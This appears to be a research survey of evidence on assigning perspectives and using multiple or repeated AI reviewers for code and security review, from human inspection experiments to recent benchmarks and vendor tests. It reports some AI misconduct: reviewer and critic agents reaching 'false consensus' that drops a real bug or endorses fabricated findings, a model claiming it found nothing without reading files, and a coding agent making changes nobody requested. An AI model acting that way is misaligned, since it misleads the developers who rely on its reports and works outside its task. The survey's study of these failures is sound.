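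Later experiments had mixed results. Regnell and colleagues report that a repeat with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies confirmed the advantage, while experiments with students in Bari and Linköping found none, and one at Strathclyde found it on only one of two documents. A meta-analysis of the five experiments offered two possible reasons for the difference. Participants in the two successful experiments knew the notation better, and they lived in the United States, where cruise control, the subject of one document, was more common than in Europe. The data were not sufficient to test either explanation. If they are right, a scenario helps people use knowledge they already have but cannot replace that knowledge.

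Longer instructions didn't help either. In an experiment with 48 students in Trondheim, readers given more detailed guidance on perspective-based reading took longer and reported fewer possible faults, and their detection rate was not significantly higher.

### Checklists as the comparison

The apparent benefit of perspective-based reading also depends on the method it is compared with. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments on teams and found no clear positive effect. On requirements documents, perspective teams were more effective than teams reading without a set method but less effective than teams with checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias, meaning the researchers' expectations may have influenced the results. Lech Madeyski and Barbara Kitchenham later corrected and re-analysed his data, according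 to the dataset's documentation, *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*.

*Using Inspection Technology* (2000) describes an experiment with design documents that had the opposite result. Teams inspected diagrams of how a program's parts fit together, and found on average 58% of the faults with perspectives and 43% with checklists. This gain was larger than any in the NASA experiment, even though checklists were the comparison method that did better in Ciolkowski's analysis of requirements documents. The type of document may explain the conflict, but so may differences in the checklists, which can range from a few vague reminders to a precise list of known mistakes.

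### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programmers who work separately make mistakes independently. They studied N-version programming, the majority-vote scheme that Eckhardt and Lee modeled mathematically. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. They scored the versions on correct output, not security.

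Each version of the program was very reliable individually. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The original paper on the experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. Their original conclusion, as quoted by Ganssle, who edits the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*, was limited to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". It also concerned only the assumption of independence. A majority vote can still help when that assumption is false, as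 in Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical case.

Keeping the teams further apart or giving them different tools may not restore independence. Brilliant and colleagues examined the faults behind the shared failures and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce them. Butler and Finelli raise a more general problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Life-critical software must fail so rarely that no practical experiment could establish that its versions fail independently, and they do not think that arguments without such evidence are strong enough to justify assuming it.

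Cost was another obstacle, because a second version cost about as much as the first. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again. The test of 48 agent-written programs still found shared failures.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

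These experiments are the original evidence for assigning perspectives, but they are not evidence about AI. Two NASA developers using the same method still differed in training and experience, so even the teams without perspectives had some variety. Copies of one model differ only in their instructions and in the randomness of text generation. Perspectives might therefore help copies of a model more than they helped people, because without them the copies would repeat more of each other's work. But the copies all have the same knowledge, while a tester on a human team may know something the designer doesn't.

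How much that last point matters is uncertain, because in the NASA experiment years of experience in a role had little relationship to how many faults a reader found from that perspective. Experienced developers were also more likely to slip back into their usual way of reading. A model could conceivably do the same and report the same familiar flaws whatever its instructions, so a perspective's name is not good evidence of what the reviewer looks for. A team can check by running each reviewer several times on code with known flaws and comparing mixed pairs with pairs that share a perspective. The Lund data allow the same comparison of pairs for the garage document.

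The scenarios also required more than most AI instructions do. Cloudflare's instructions to its security reviewer, for example, are closer to a specialised checklist. An AI equivalent of the tester's scenario would have the access-control reviewer write a test in which the owner of account 7 requests account 8's invoices, then work out from the code what would happen. The human results do not show whether this would work better for a model. However, they suggest that a fair test of an AI ensemble should compare it with the same number of reviewers who all have one good, complete checklist, since it would more easily outperform reviewers given only a vague request to find problems.

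A coordinator can lose real flaws when merging reviewers' findings, and human inspectors did too. In three of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues summarise, inspectors met to combine their lists, and the faults they lost in the meeting offset the new ones they found.

AI reviewers are much easier to experiment on than people. A NASA developer could read each document only once, because they would remember its faults, and Basili and colleagues estimated that each participant cost more than $1,000 for the two days. A fresh model session retains nothing from earlier ones, so researchers can test a model on the same code under every set of instructions, in any order, and include the control group that the NASA experiment lacked.

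## Controlled tests of AI reviewers with assigned roles

A fair test of assigned perspectives would compare AI reviewers that each get one part of a security checklist with an equal number that each get all of it, using the same model and code. No one seems to have published exactly this comparison for security flaws yet, but a bachelor's thesis from Brno University of Technology comes close.

### One analyst against seven specialists

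In *Communicative Agents for Code Security*, Brnák (2025) built two systems in which AI reviewers give feedback to a model that writes code. One system has a single general security analyst, while the other has seven specialists, each assigned one category from the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a published classification of security errors. The categories include input validation, misuse of programming interfaces, error handling, and problems of timing and shared state.

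The input-validation specialist's instructions assign the model the role of a security analyst in that field, mention that it is one of seven specialists, and limit it to six kinds of problem, including injection, buffer overflows and mismatched data types. All seven specialists must report only vulnerabilities visible in the code and give each one a severity, a one-sentence description and a one-sentence fix. Brnák added the rule about visible code because the models kept reporting theoretical problems and problems outside their categories.

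In both systems, the coding model writes a program, and the reviewers either approve it or send back feedback for a revision. In the seven-specialist system, a coordinator merges the seven reports and makes that decision. The loop produces at most three versions of the program. In early trials, the loop usually ended within three rounds or never ended, and in some of the endless cases the coding model kept fixing one problem and introducing another.

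A single model played every role, either Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) or Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion). Both are well behind current models. Each system attempted every task three times. The tasks were 29 Python prompts adapted from an earlier study of GitHub Copilot and 121 from the SecurityEval collection. The models generated all the code, and Brnák scored only its security. A program counted as vulnerable if any of three static analysis tools (CodeQL, Bandit and Semgrep) flagged it. The table shows the share of syntactically valid programs that the tools flagged.

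| Model and tasks | No reviewer | One analyst | Seven specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 29 tasks | 94.3% | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, 29 tasks | 85.9% | 80.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama, 121 tasks | 63% | 42% | 43% |
| Qwen, 121 tasks | 57% | 39% | 32% |

Both kinds of review lowered the share of flagged programs in all four experiments. With Qwen, seven specialists beat one analyst by 37 points on the small set of tasks and by about 7 on the large one. With Llama, the single analyst did slightly better on both sets.

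Brnák concludes that the specialists were generally more consistent, based partly on average severity scores that mostly favour them. Some of those averages look wrong, so the counts of flagged programs are safer evidence. For the 29 tasks, the thesis gives Llama and Qwen identical averages without review and nearly identical ones with it. It also gives Llama's single analyst an average Semgrep score of 3.05, although its task-by-task account reports zero for that analyst throughout.

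Even the counts are weak evidence of what the reviewers found, because Brnák scored the finished programs and not the reviewers' reports, so there are no precision or recall figures for any specialist. Nobody ran the programs to check that they worked, so the coding model could have removed a flaw by removing the feature that contained it. The static analysers would also probably pass a program with a missing ownership check, like the one in the invoice function. An access-control specialist might be most useful for finding that kind of flaw, but this scoring would give it no credit for doing so.

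The specialists also used more computation. Each round took two model calls with one analyst (one to write the code and one to review it) and nine with the specialists, or at most 6 calls against 27 over three rounds. Repeated runs of a general analyst can catch flaws that a single run misses, so the extra calls alone could account for some of Qwen's improvement. Seven reviewers also have more chances to object than one, which may send the code back for more revisions.

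Brnák did not test seven general analysts with the same coordinator, a control that would have separated the effect of specialisation from the effect of using more analysts. He suggests trying other numbers of specialists between one and seven, but this would still change both at once. The Llama results are informative even without this control, because combining specialisation with several times as many analysts produced no improvement over one analyst.

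### Every combination of four analysers

Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification with Compound Vulnerability Detection*, tested all 15 combinations of four agents in CodeX-Verify, a system that checks a code sample in under 200 milliseconds without running it. The agents, which cover correctness, security, performance and style, are rule-based analysers, not language models. For example, the security agent searches for dangerous functions and text that looks like a password, while the correctness agent measures things such as how deeply the code nests its conditions. The study therefore tests whether several analysers with different targets beat one, but it can't show whether instructions change what a model finds.

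Rajan used 99 short Python samples, 29 written by hand to imitate failures in AI-written patches and 70 generated by Claude. He labelled 71 as flawed and 28 as sound. Most of the flaws were not security flaws. The description of the dataset lists 16 samples with security vulnerabilities, but the results list only eight. The full system flagged seven of those eight.

The full system flagged 54 of the 71 flawed samples (76.1%) and 14 of the 28 sound ones, a false-positive rate of 50%. Rajan attributes 43% of the false positives to missing exception handling, which he thinks a business could reasonably require even where the code works without it. Overall, the system classified 68.7% of the samples correctly, less than the 71.7% it would have scored by flagging every sample.

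The test of combinations used only 29 samples. From the published percentages, 24 of these were flawed and five were sound.

| Agents | Flawed samples caught, of 24 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 19 | 75.9% |
| Security | 1 | 20.7% |
| Performance | 0 | 17.2% |
| Style | 0 | 17.2% |
| Correctness, performance | 20 | 79.3% |
| Correctness, style | 19 | 75.9% |
| Correctness, security | 17 | 69.0% |
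| Security, performance | 2 | 24.1% |
| Security, style | 1 | 20.7% |
| Performance, style | 0 | 17.2% |
| Correctness, performance, style | 20 | 79.3% |
| Correctness, security, performance | 18 | 72.4% |
| Correctness, security, style | 17 | 69.0% |
| Security, performance, style | 2 | 24.1% |
| All four | 18 | 72.4% |

Every combination that included the correctness agent wrongly flagged two of the five sound samples, and the others flagged none.

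Rajan's main claim is that four agents improve accuracy by 39.7 points over one. That figure compares all four agents together (72.4%) with the average of the four single agents (32.8%), three of which caught almost nothing. The correctness agent alone scored 75.9%, better than all four together. Average accuracy rises with the number of agents, but mainly because larger combinations are more likely to include the correctness agent. Among combinations that include it, average accuracy falls from 75.9% with one agent to 74.7% with two, 73.6% with three and 72.4% with four. With so few samples, these small differences mean little, but they do not support the claim of steady improvement.

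Adding the security agent to the correctness agent reduced the number of flawed samples caught from 19 to 17. The number could fall only because CodeX-Verify doesn't keep every finding. It scores each agent's output and averages the scores, giving security the most weight. A clean security score can probably outweigh a real correctness problem, so the system loses flaws that an agent found, much as a majority vote does.

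The correlations between the agents' scores were low, from 0.05 to 0.25, which Rajan takes as confirmation that they catch different bugs. But an agent that flags almost nothing will also correlate weakly with one that flags a lot. The covariance formula depends on whether the agents find the same real flaws, and in the test of combinations, two of the four agents found no real flaws on their own.

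Rajan also offers a proof that several agents are better than one, using mutual information, which here measures how much an agent's output reveals about whether the code has a bug. Four agents provide the information from one of them plus whatever each of the others adds. No addition can be negative, so four agents never provide less information than the best one. To show that they provide more, Rajan assumes that the agents do not merely repeat one another. He supports this by saying that they check different categories, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

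The theorem also assumes that the agents' outputs are independent for any given piece of code. Agents that follow fixed rules always meet this assumption, however much they overlap, because the code determines every output. Even if the proof holds, it covers only the information available to the system, not the decision the system makes with it. A poor rule for combining the outputs can waste that information, as the weighted average seems to have done.

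### A reviewer and a critic

In *Adversarial Review*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Qiu and Gill (2026) gave two AI reviewers different jobs instead of different kinds of flaws to look for. A reviewer reads the code, and a critic checks the review for false positives and missed bugs. They can argue for up to five rounds while the code stays unchanged, and then the agent that wrote the code revises it. The experiments measured general code quality and did not score security flaws separately.

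The first test used 105 programming-contest problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and hidden tests to judge the generated programs. Unlike the Brno thesis, it included a second reviewer with no separate role. The coding agent solved 77% of the problems both without review and with one reviewer, and 75% with two reviewers who had the same instructions. It solved 82% with a system of three reviewers and a coordinator, and 87% with the reviewer and critic.

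Adding a second reviewer with the same instructions therefore brought no gain over one reviewer, while adding a critic came with a gain of 10 points. But the system with the critic could also use more computation than the one with two identical reviewers, even though both had the same number of agents. The two identical reviewers each reported once, and the coding agent then made one revision. The reviewer and critic could argue for several rounds, and the coding agent could revise its program again after each new review. Some of the gain may have come from these extra revisions.

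The advantage disappeared when the researchers tested the reviews themselves. They used 100 real pull requests from GitHub and had GPT-5.2 compare the AI comments with those of human reviewers. They did not report separate results for generated code. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The reviewer and critic scored 0.457, below one reviewer (0.495) and two identical reviewers (0.503). A correct comment can lower the score if the human reviewer did not make it, but this applies to every AI system.

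In one case that Qiu and Gill examined, the reviewer approved a change that contained a bug. The critic pointed out the bug, which the researchers later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic withdrew its objection, and the final review left out the bug. Qiu and Gill use the term false consensus for cases like this, where agents agree without enough evidence. It is particularly misleading because the result looks as if two reviewers independently approved the code.

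False consensus can also produce false positives. In another case, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three doubtful ones. The critic accepted them all and added another speculative one. GPT-5.2 judged three of the five resulting comments to be fabricated.

The same thing could happen with the invoice function. Suppose a critic points out that a customer can read another customer's invoices, and the reviewer answers that the `login_required` line protects the page. That line only checks that somebody is logged in, but a critic under pressure to agree might accept the answer because it sounds relevant, and drop a real flaw.

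The researchers responded by changing the instructions. The critic now had to agree, disagree and cite specific code, or raise a concern without citing code. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug. To refute the bug in the invoice function, the reviewer would need to find a line that compares the account's owner with the logged-in user, and there isn't one.

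With this change the score rose to 0.533, the highest of the systems tested. The number of agents and the way they communicated stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the wording of the instructions matters. However, the researchers wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same set of pull requests, so the result is less certain than one from fresh pull requests would be.

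In a final test, the agent tried to fix 500 real software issues. Adding the reviewer and critic raised its success rate from 71.6% to 75.2% but used about 4.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. The test did not include a single agent given the same number of tokens. In one failure, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, and the critic did not reject the question as irrelevant. The coding agent then made changes that nobody had requested, and its patch failed the hidden tests. A false positive can therefore lead to a faulty patch if another agent acts on it automatically.

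### Flaws from one company's records

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, by two Airbnb engineers, tests single reviewers on vulnerabilities from the company's own records. This shows how reviewers handle a real business's security flaws, which programming contests and short samples don't. The study used production code, reported no separate results for generated code, and scored only security.

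The engineers started from tickets for vulnerabilities that the company had confirmed and fixed. Each flaw must be present in the code just before its fix and absent just after. For a repository test, an AI judge compared these two versions, and the engineers kept the 49 cases in which it detected the flaw only in the earlier version. For a pull-request test, an AI tool suggested which earlier change had introduced each flaw, and one of the engineers checked the suggestions by hand. This test had 40 cases after the engineers excluded flaws that several changes had introduced together.

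The reviewers never saw the tickets. They could read files, list folders and search for file names, but could not run code. Afterwards, GPT-5.5 judged whether fixing the reported problems would have substantially mitigated the known flaw.

| Model | Flaws found in 40 pull requests | Flaws found in 49 repository cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
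| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

Newer models have since replaced all three. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have favoured it. After the engineers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained statistically significant.

The two tests used different instructions. For pull requests, the instructions were to report only new problems and to prefer missing a theoretical issue over raising a false alarm. For repositories, they were to carry out an audit by mapping where outside data enters, tracing that data to dangerous operations, and then checking that every entry point has working access control. With the audit instructions, the reviewers made about twice as many file reads and searches, and Opus 4.7 made nearly three times as many. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 reported that it had found nothing without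 having looked at any files.

An instruction to follow particular steps might therefore help a reviewer by making it search longer. This would fit the human experiments, in which the scenarios required readers to do specific work. But the repository reviewers also received a list of files to audit, based on the files the fix had changed, so they knew roughly where to look. The instructions may not be the reason they found more.

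The engineers also had GPT-5.5 study the missed flaws and rewrite the instructions. After one rewrite, GPT-5.5 found two more of the 40 flaws in pull requests and Sonnet 4.6 found one fewer. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, even though the engineers tested the new instructions on the same flaws that had guided the rewrite.

Individual runs show why a second reviewer could help. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 both read code that let a caller bypass an access check. Sonnet described the code as unconventionally written, while GPT-5.5 recognised that anyone could use it to carry out a privileged operation without logging in. But GPT-5.5 reported nothing after reading three files that loaded data in a well-known unsafe way, a pattern Sonnet reliably found. The study did not combine the models' findings, so it does not show how many more flaws they would have found together.

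All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw:

- business-logic errors and ways to exhaust a system's resources
- known vulnerabilities in outside software that the code depends on
- disclosure of data fields that only the company knows to be sensitive
- attacks in which user input passes through a long chain of services

A reviewer with the resource-exhaustion perspective might help with the first of these. A new perspective alone would not be enough for outside software, where the reviewer also needs a vulnerability database, or for sensitive fields, where it needs the company's own list. Zietsman's proposal to write down domain rules for the reviewer addresses the same problem.

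The scoring may also explain some of the apparent misses. In one repository case, Sonnet missed the private-message leak described in the ticket but reported eight other findings about missing access checks on five related endpoints (addresses where the service accepts requests). All eight could have been real vulnerabilities, but they did not count toward Sonnet's score because the study measured recall against one known flaw per case and did not measure precision.

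### Tests that account for computation

The recent study most relevant to the cost of extra reviewers is *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). It uses 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, dating from 2015 to 2026, each containing a bug that people later identified. The main measure is whether a reviewer's five highest-ranked findings include the known bug. The study covers bugs in general, without separate detection rates for security flaws, and does not separate generated code from code that people wrote.

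The researchers tried several ways to use more computation. In one, a coordinator merged three or five independent reviews, from either one model or several. In another, a coordinator chose directions for further investigation and sent an agent to pursue each. Comparing these two designs comes fairly close to testing the effect of assigned roles, but the second coordinator decides how many agents to send, so the amount of work can differ between the designs.

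In the summary figures, multi-agent review improved bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while a new prompt for a single reviewer improved it by up to 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost. The standard prompt had encouraged the model to report only important findings. The new one asked it to be comprehensive and rank its findings by severity.

The scoring may have favored the new prompt. With the standard prompt, most models reported only two or three findings per change, so they often left places in the top five empty. A prompt that asks for more findings fills those places, and false findings don't lower the score because the study measured recall, not precision. The study therefore can't show how many more false positives developers would have had to read. Even so, the result sets a demanding standard for ensembles, since seven specialists may look much less effective when compared with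 one reviewer given a thorough prompt instead of a cautious one.

A single reviewer can also use more computation by reasoning for longer. When Yang and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of one smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from lowest to highest, its detection rate rose from 36% to 57%, at about 23 times the cost. A team that can afford several specialists should therefore compare them with one reviewer on the same budget, as well as with several reviewers without roles.

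*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) focuses on security, comparing two specialised security systems with eight AI agents that review code directly, on 265 vulnerability cases. Each run has a 60-minute limit but no limit on turns or tokens, and the agents use different models, software and reasoning settings. This is a reasonable way to compare products as a customer might use them, but it can't isolate the effect of a role.

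The missing control would be simple to add to Brnák's experiment. Seven reviewers would each receive all seven category lists, with the same coordinator and three-round limit, so both ensembles could make at most 27 model calls. The reviewers' reports would need scoring against known flaws, including logic flaws that static analysers miss. Recording token use would also matter, because reviewers with longer checklists may do more work in each call.

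## Comparisons of repeated runs and different models

Seven reviewers with the same complete checklist would probably still return seven different reports, especially if they ran on different models. GitHub now sells a review service that relies on this variation. Most of the evidence on how much the variation helps comes from GitHub and other companies with a commercial interest.

### Three models on the same three projects

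In November 2026, the software security company Echo published a comparison of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. Each model used Echo's search software to examine the same versions of three widely used open-source projects (two Java libraries and a JavaScript package). Echo looked only for security flaws, and the published accounts do not separate generated code from human-written code.

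The nine runs produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 152, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, says Echo removed repeated reports, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives. That left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

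The models rated 74 of the 152 findings as High or Critical. After setting duplicates aside, Echo put 55 of these through automated proof-of-concept testing, which tries to trigger the flaw, and 42 passed. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the 42 may count some bugs more than once, and Echo said that a pass did not mean the projects' maintainers had confirmed the flaw. Echo did not test the findings rated Medium or Low.

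| Model | Findings that passed | Search time | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 25 | 198 minutes | $303 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 174 minutes | $22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 24 minutes | $30 |

The costs reflect Echo's access terms. Mythos had the most passes overall but did not lead on every project. GPT-5.6 Sol had six of the seven passes on one of the two Java libraries, and GLM-5.3 found six validated issues in the second that the other two models missed.

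Selecting findings to test by their severity ratings is a weakness of the study, because the models judged severity poorly. GLM-5.3 rated one issue in the JavaScript package Critical, Mythos rated it High, and GPT-5.6 Sol considered it documented behaviour, but testing showed that its severity was Low. Of the 55 findings tested, only 31 kept a rating of High. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes an earlier Echo analysis of 27 published vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. Understatement also affected this study, because Echo never tested a previously known flaw that Mythos 5.1 had found but rated Medium.

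### Why the findings barely overlap

Echo interprets the low overlap as evidence that different models find different flaws. Its researcher Yuval Saggie argues that a defender using one model might never see the vulnerability that an attacker is about to exploit with another. That would follow if the models had complementary strengths. But the overlap would also be low if each model found a small and largely random share of the flaws, or if many of the 121 issues were false positives.

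Low recall alone can reproduce Echo's numbers almost exactly. Suppose the three projects contain 288 flaws and each model independently has a one in six chance of finding each flaw, so no model has any special strength. On average, 100 flaws would be found by exactly one model, 20 by two, 1.3 by all three, and 167 by none.

Errors also reduce overlap, because two models will seldom report the same nonexistent flaw. Thirteen of Echo's 55 tested findings (24%) failed, although a failed test doesn't prove that a finding is false. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives with several models before it adapted them to the code they were searching. If 24% of the 121 issues were errors, and no two models shared one, about 71 of the 100 single-model issues would be real.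 The remaining numbers would fit a total of 177 flaws, with each model having a 22% chance of finding each flaw. Errors at this rate would therefore explain the low overlap only if recall were also low, though the untested findings could contain many more errors.

Other tests also suggest that recall is this low. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* scored models on finding vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had 75% precision but only 24.7% recall, and a Claude Mythos model had 80% precision and 13.9% recall. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall among the leading results, at 38.2%. Most of what these models reported was real, but they missed most of the known flaws.

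Pooling runs does not necessarily solve this. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 old logic bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite, and ran each method three times per bug. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that a reviewer with only the source code found 11 of the 21 across its three runs. When Anthropic also supplied the rule the code was supposed to follow, the reviewer found 20. The test did not score security separately or distinguish generated code, but its scoring was unusually strict, since a finding counted only if the model supplied an input that made the faulty version behave differently from the repaired one.

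The gain from supplying the rule supports Zietsman's proposal to write domain rules down for the reviewer. The 11 bugs found without the rule may overstate how well a reviewer would do on new code, because the bugs were already public. When Anthropic asked models about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled between eight and all ten of those disclosed through 2024. Nine of the bugs were not recognised by any model. Mythos 5.2, the strongest model that Help Net Security mentions, found only five of those nine in review, compared with 15 of all 21.

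### What repeated runs can tell

Echo ran each model only once on each project, so its study cannot separate differences between models from ordinary variation between runs. A second run of each model would help a great deal. In Echo's data, a model had about a 16% chance of reporting an issue that another particular model had reported. If a second Mythos run repeated only about 16% of the first run's findings, the choice of model would hardly matter, and a team could get the same variety by running one model again. If it repeated 80%, the models would differ consistently in what they report. Echo would still have to validate all the findings to know whether those differences were strengths, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

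GPT-5.6 Sol had six passes on one library and only two on the other projects combined. The six passes may reflect a real strength, but they could also come from a single run in which the model followed one productive line of search and found several related flaws. In another run, it could miss that line altogether.

Experiments with repeated runs found both kinds of variation. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. According to the security training company PentesterLab (2026), pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models but also left more findings to check. The improved coverage is evidence that a model's findings vary by chance from run to run.

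A case in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* looks more like a lasting difference between models. The security company Vidoc gave two models the code containing a known vulnerability in the OpenBSD operating system. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. Three runs are few, though. A model with a 30% chance of finding a flaw in each run would miss it in all three about a third of the time.

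The instructions and surrounding software can matter as much as the model, so a ranking of models from one set-up may not hold in another. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test on what appears to be the same OpenBSD flaw. Each model had eight runs and was told little more than to find the vulnerability in the file. Given the whole file, none of the five models, including Opus 4.6, produced a completely correct finding. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, identifying the right function in all eight runs but making it the main finding in only one.

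Even so, Cloudflare reports that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same target. Small models can contribute too. In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, a Qwen model running on a laptop searched a financial app and a voting app. It reported about as many findings as much larger models did, including some that no other model reported. These findings could still include many errors, for the same reasons as in Echo's study.

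Cost complicates the choice between models. For the $303 that Echo spent on Mythos, it could have run GLM-5.3 on all three projects more than 13 times. Those runs might have found more flaws than one Mythos run did, or they might have kept finding the same few. They would also have produced more findings to validate, and Echo judged GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three models at identifying which flaws an attacker could exploit.

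### ReviewBench and its answer key

A fairer comparison would give every set-up the same code, the same budget and the same list of known flaws. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced a GitHub benchmark in October that comes fairly close. It contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. Its mix of languages and repository sizes follows GitHub as a whole, but it includes fewer tiny changes, so it better tests the larger changes, where several reviewers should be most useful. The published results do not separate generated code from other code. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, has a different benchmark that is also called ReviewBench.

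According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, GitHub built ReviewBench's answer key by gathering possible issues from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged reports of the same issue and assessed each issue against the same criteria.

Any answer key of known issues will be incomplete, so ReviewBench scores each reviewer in two ways. Grounded scores count only the issues in the key. Augmented scores also credit other findings that an AI judge considers valid. Suppose the key lists four issues in a change, and a reviewer reports five findings, of which two are in the key, two are real but unlisted, and one is false. Its grounded recall is 50% (two of four), its grounded precision is 40% (two of five), and its augmented precision is 80% (four of five). GitHub compares systems mainly on grounded recall and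 uses the augmented scores to judge each system individually. This is sensible because the key is the same for every system, while the extra findings differ.

Using AI models to build the key could favour reviewers based on those same models. If one model contributed an issue that no other source noticed, a reviewer built on that model would be more likely to find it again. GitHub's Copilot is one of the systems the benchmark scores, so it matters how much of the key came from Copilot or the models behind it. Help Net Security's account doesn't break down the key by source.

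A smaller problem is that ReviewBench's public leaderboard updates a system's score only if the new one is higher. Since reviewers' scores vary by chance, a company could move up by submitting the same system several times.

### Two models for the price of one

GitHub used ReviewBench to test whether a second model is worth its cost. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at a budget of $3 per review. Together they caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model set-up caught 61.3%.

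Both set-ups had the same budget, so extra spending does not explain the mixed set-up's better results, though it might explain the gains in several of the experiments with assigned roles. Yang and colleagues found a relative improvement of 4.7% from multi-agent review at more than five times the cost. GitHub's figures amount to a relative improvement of 8% at no extra cost.

The gain is still modest. The best one-model set-up missed 38.7% of the critical bugs and the two models together missed 33.8%, about one-eighth fewer. Pogorelec does not give the number of critical bugs. If there were 200, the difference would be about ten bugs, which could plausibly be due to chance. The number of runs in the one-model set-up is also unclear. If it used several, the result isolates the benefit of mixing models, but if it used one long run, some of the gain may come from having more than one reviewer.

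These figures cover all kinds of critical bugs. ReviewBench can report security issues separately, but the published comparison does not. Two models could therefore be better at finding crashes but no better at finding missing permission checks.

GitHub has also tested repeated runs on everyday changes, in the cheapest tier of Copilot's code review. It replaced a single reviewer with several independent runs merged into one review. Help Net Security reports that recall rose by 13.6%, and that the share of comments that an AI model judged to have prompted a code change rose by 8%. The cost per review fell by 8%, so each run must have been cheaper than the old single review. This is encouraging for replacing one expensive run with several cheap ones, but it does not show what repeating the original reviewer would have achieved.

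### Lite, Balanced and Max

Copilot's code review now has three tiers, which differ in how many reviewers they use and how they filter the findings. In the published description, no tier assigns different kinds of flaw to different reviewers. The table combines Pogorelec's figures for each tier.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 3 | 8, across three models |
| Filter | Voting | AI validator | AI validator |
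| Comments pointing to real issues | Below 75% | 75% | Below 75% |
| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Findings per review | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | About 2 |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

Max caught the largest estimated share of issues, but GitHub tested it on different code. The experiments on Lite and Balanced covered 1.4 million pull requests, including ones from outside the company. Max ran on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. Professional engineers at two large companies may make different mistakes from GitHub's other users, and their changes may be larger or easier to review. These differences could explain some of the six-point gap between Balanced and Max.

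Recall is also uncertain because GitHub's production tests estimate it from how much more human review a change needs. If engineers look less carefully after eight AI reviewers have finished, they will find fewer remaining problems, and Max will appear to have caught more. It is unclear from the accounts whether GitHub checked for this.

Taken at face value, the figures show steeply diminishing returns. Max costs about 42 times as much as Lite and catches ten more of every hundred issues. A team could reasonably pay that much to review code that handles payments, but hardly to review every change. GitHub intends Lite for checks during development and Max for a final pass before merging a change.

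The comparison between Lite and Balanced is more reliable because both ran on the same broad population. Balanced did better with fewer reviewers, but the results can't show how much of the difference came from using a validator instead of a vote. The two tiers probably also use different models, since GitHub's *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026) describes Balanced as using a model with stronger reasoning.

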